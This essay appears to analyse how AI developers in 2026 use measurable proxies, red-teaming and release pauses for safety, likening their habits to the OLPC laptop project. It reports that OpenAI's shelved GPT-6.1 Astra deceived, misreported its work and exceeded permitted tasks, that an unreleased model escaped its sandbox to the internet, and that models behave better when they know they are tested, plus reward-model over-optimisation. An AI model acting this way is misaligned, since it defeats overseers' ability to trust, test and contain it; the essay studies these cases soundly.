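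In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model until January, although its policy no longer required it to delay. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, Scripps News reports. Amodei said the company wanted better alignment and security for the next generation than it had. The old promise would have required something close to this, which suggests that the revision was not simply permission to go faster. But the delay is the company's own choice, and nobody can hold it to a standard it did not write down. Anthropic will decide in January whether it is satisfied, and smaller research projects have continued in the meantime.

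### Measurable stand-ins for alignment

OLPC counted laptops partly because learning is hard to measure. Alignment is also hard to measure, so researchers use measurable proxies that they hope will rise and fall with it.

Developers commonly ask people to choose between pairs of answers, build a second model that predicts those choices, and train the AI system to score well with the second model. That model only approximates what people want. In one experiment that Großmann cites, harder training against the approximation at first improved the results on a better measure and then made them worse. A system's score can therefore keep rising while its behaviour moves further from what the developer wanted.

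Researchers have the same problem when they choose which failures to work on. In a study from August 2026, automated researchers, meaning AI systems that carry out research, mitigated ten chosen alignment failures. This is useful because each of those failures could matter, but it doesn't show that the systems they worked on had become aligned, since the next serious failure may not resemble any of the ten. In a fairer trial, one group would choose the failures for the automated researchers to work on, and another would test the result for failures those researchers had never seen. Success on the chosen failures would be better evidence of alignment if the unseen failures were also reduced.

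Anthropic's published safety goals are another example. In February 2026, the company set a goal of finding ways around its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders who try to do so for a reward. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists this goal as complete on October 6, almost three months early. The company had built an automated system and compared its results with those of reward schemes it ran on its biological weapons safeguards between April and September.

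This was a real goal with a deadline, and Anthropic had written beforehand that it was only moderately confident of reaching it. But Anthropic said the goal was meant to prepare it for attackers more sophisticated than it could simulate, possibly with state backing. Doing better than a few hundred volunteers does not show that its safeguards would stop such attackers. Anthropic also assessed the result itself. An outside team could repeat the comparison, and a stronger team could look for attacks that the automated system had missed.

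The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) describes a November 30 essay in which OpenAI proposes that developers show that their safeguards are adequate before their models pass certain levels of capability. OpenAI would define these levels mainly by perplexity, a proxy for capability that measures how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity means better predictions, and a model that typically gives the right next word a 1 in 20 chance has a perplexity of about 20.

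Perplexity is easy to check and hard to dispute, which should help with the vagueness that troubled Anthropic. But it does not measure whether a model obeys instructions or can use tools to break into a computer. Training a model to use tools could make it much more dangerous while barely changing its perplexity. OpenAI seems aware of this. It also wants to use other tests, and to judge the first level mainly by whether people can still monitor the model.

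These proxies cause trouble when people forget what they stand for. OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly described their proxies as steps or indicators, and Anthropic calls its own tests inconclusive. The evidence that researchers define alignment by what they can measure comes mainly from Smart and colleagues' review of papers up to 2024, not from the companies' recent policies.

### Urgency as a reason not to test

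Negroponte refused to run pilot projects because he thought children's needs were too urgent to wait. The same mechanism would occur in AI safety if a developer skipped a test it could have run, or ignored the result, because a delay would harm the developer too much.

Developers are in a hurry. According to UA.News, Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, so it must now also satisfy shareholders. Amodei admits that a company that leads in order to set a good example also speeds up everyone else. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade-off, because Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and its standard of safety is still far too weak.

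Amodei's own proposal gives a rough idea of how much competition reduces caution. He suggests that companies should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that his company will wait 14 days for now, less than a quarter of the time he thinks everyone should take. The obvious reason is fear of falling behind, though the company may have other reasons for starting with a shorter trial.

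Haste can also make a test useless even when it is run. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial of whether its models could help people with dangerous biology, and the results were ambiguous. When the company could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold, it sensibly applied the stricter safeguards as though it had. But trials like this, the most careful kind of test, take so long that people are using more powerful models before the trials end.

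None of this shows that a major developer has done what Negroponte did. The best evidence against the charge is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026. Internal tests found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that it also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking first. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the decision on September 28, the day before its annual developer conference. OpenAI would have had good reason to want a new product at that time.

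A safety test changed a commercial decision at OpenAI. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* calls it a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds, and adds that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which it doesn't name. Such cases could be rare because most models are good enough or because companies seldom withhold a model because of a test. Telling which would require knowing how often models fail such tests and are released anyway, and only the companies know that. Shelving the model also cost OpenAI less than it might seem, because the company could keep selling the previous version.

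OpenAI also paused training twice. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. The second pause followed the escape to the internet in September and lasted 11 days. According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI later said that this pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. OpenAI did not know whether other companies were following comparable standards.

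These pauses are weaker evidence than the shelved model. OpenAI paused because something had already gone wrong, whereas testing revealed a problem with GPT-6.1 Astra before the public had the model. Eleven days is also a short time to examine and repair a complicated system, although OpenAI used them to attack its own defences and found real faults. Still, a company that put speed above everything else would not have paused.

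Anthropic's delay in November differs from both pauses because, by Amodei's account, no accident prompted it. Rumours of an alarming breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend before the announcement, but Anthropic had not confirmed them and some experts dismissed them. Nolan reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders from the teams that build its models. Its shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened. This is only one morning's trading, but it is some evidence against the idea that investors always punish caution.

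The pauses also bear on an assumption in the argument behind Anthropic's revised policy, that if one company stopped, the others would press ahead. In the autumn of 2026 the heads of both companies called for a slower pace, and each company held back some of its own work within about three months of the other. This is encouraging, but the delays were short and other developers may have used the time to catch up. Showing whether the assumption is wrong would require a longer pause and records of what competitors did during it.

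### How well the evidence supports each mechanism

In the table below, "documented" means that the mechanism has clearly operated in at least one major company's safety work. "Partly documented" means that some of what it requires has happened, and "conjectural" means that it is plausible but no clear case is known. The ratings do not measure how much damage a mechanism has done.

| Mechanism | Rating | Evidence for | Evidence against |
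|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored context | Documented | Developers wrongly believed that test environments were isolated; models can score better on safety tests when they know about testing | Developers now attack their own defences and publish some of the faults |
| Missing institutions | Partly documented | The White House accord is voluntary, outside assessors cannot stop a release, and Illinois's audits begin only in 2028 | The EU has had enforcement powers since August 2026 |
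| Redefined goals | Documented for Anthropic's pledge; partly documented for measurable proxies | Anthropic dropped its promise to wait for adequate safeguards and grades its own replacement goals | It explained the change openly, kept its existing safeguards and later delayed a model anyway |
| Urgency as a reason not to test | Conjectural | Companies feel strong competitive pressure, and new models overtake slow laboratory studies | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests and twice paused training |
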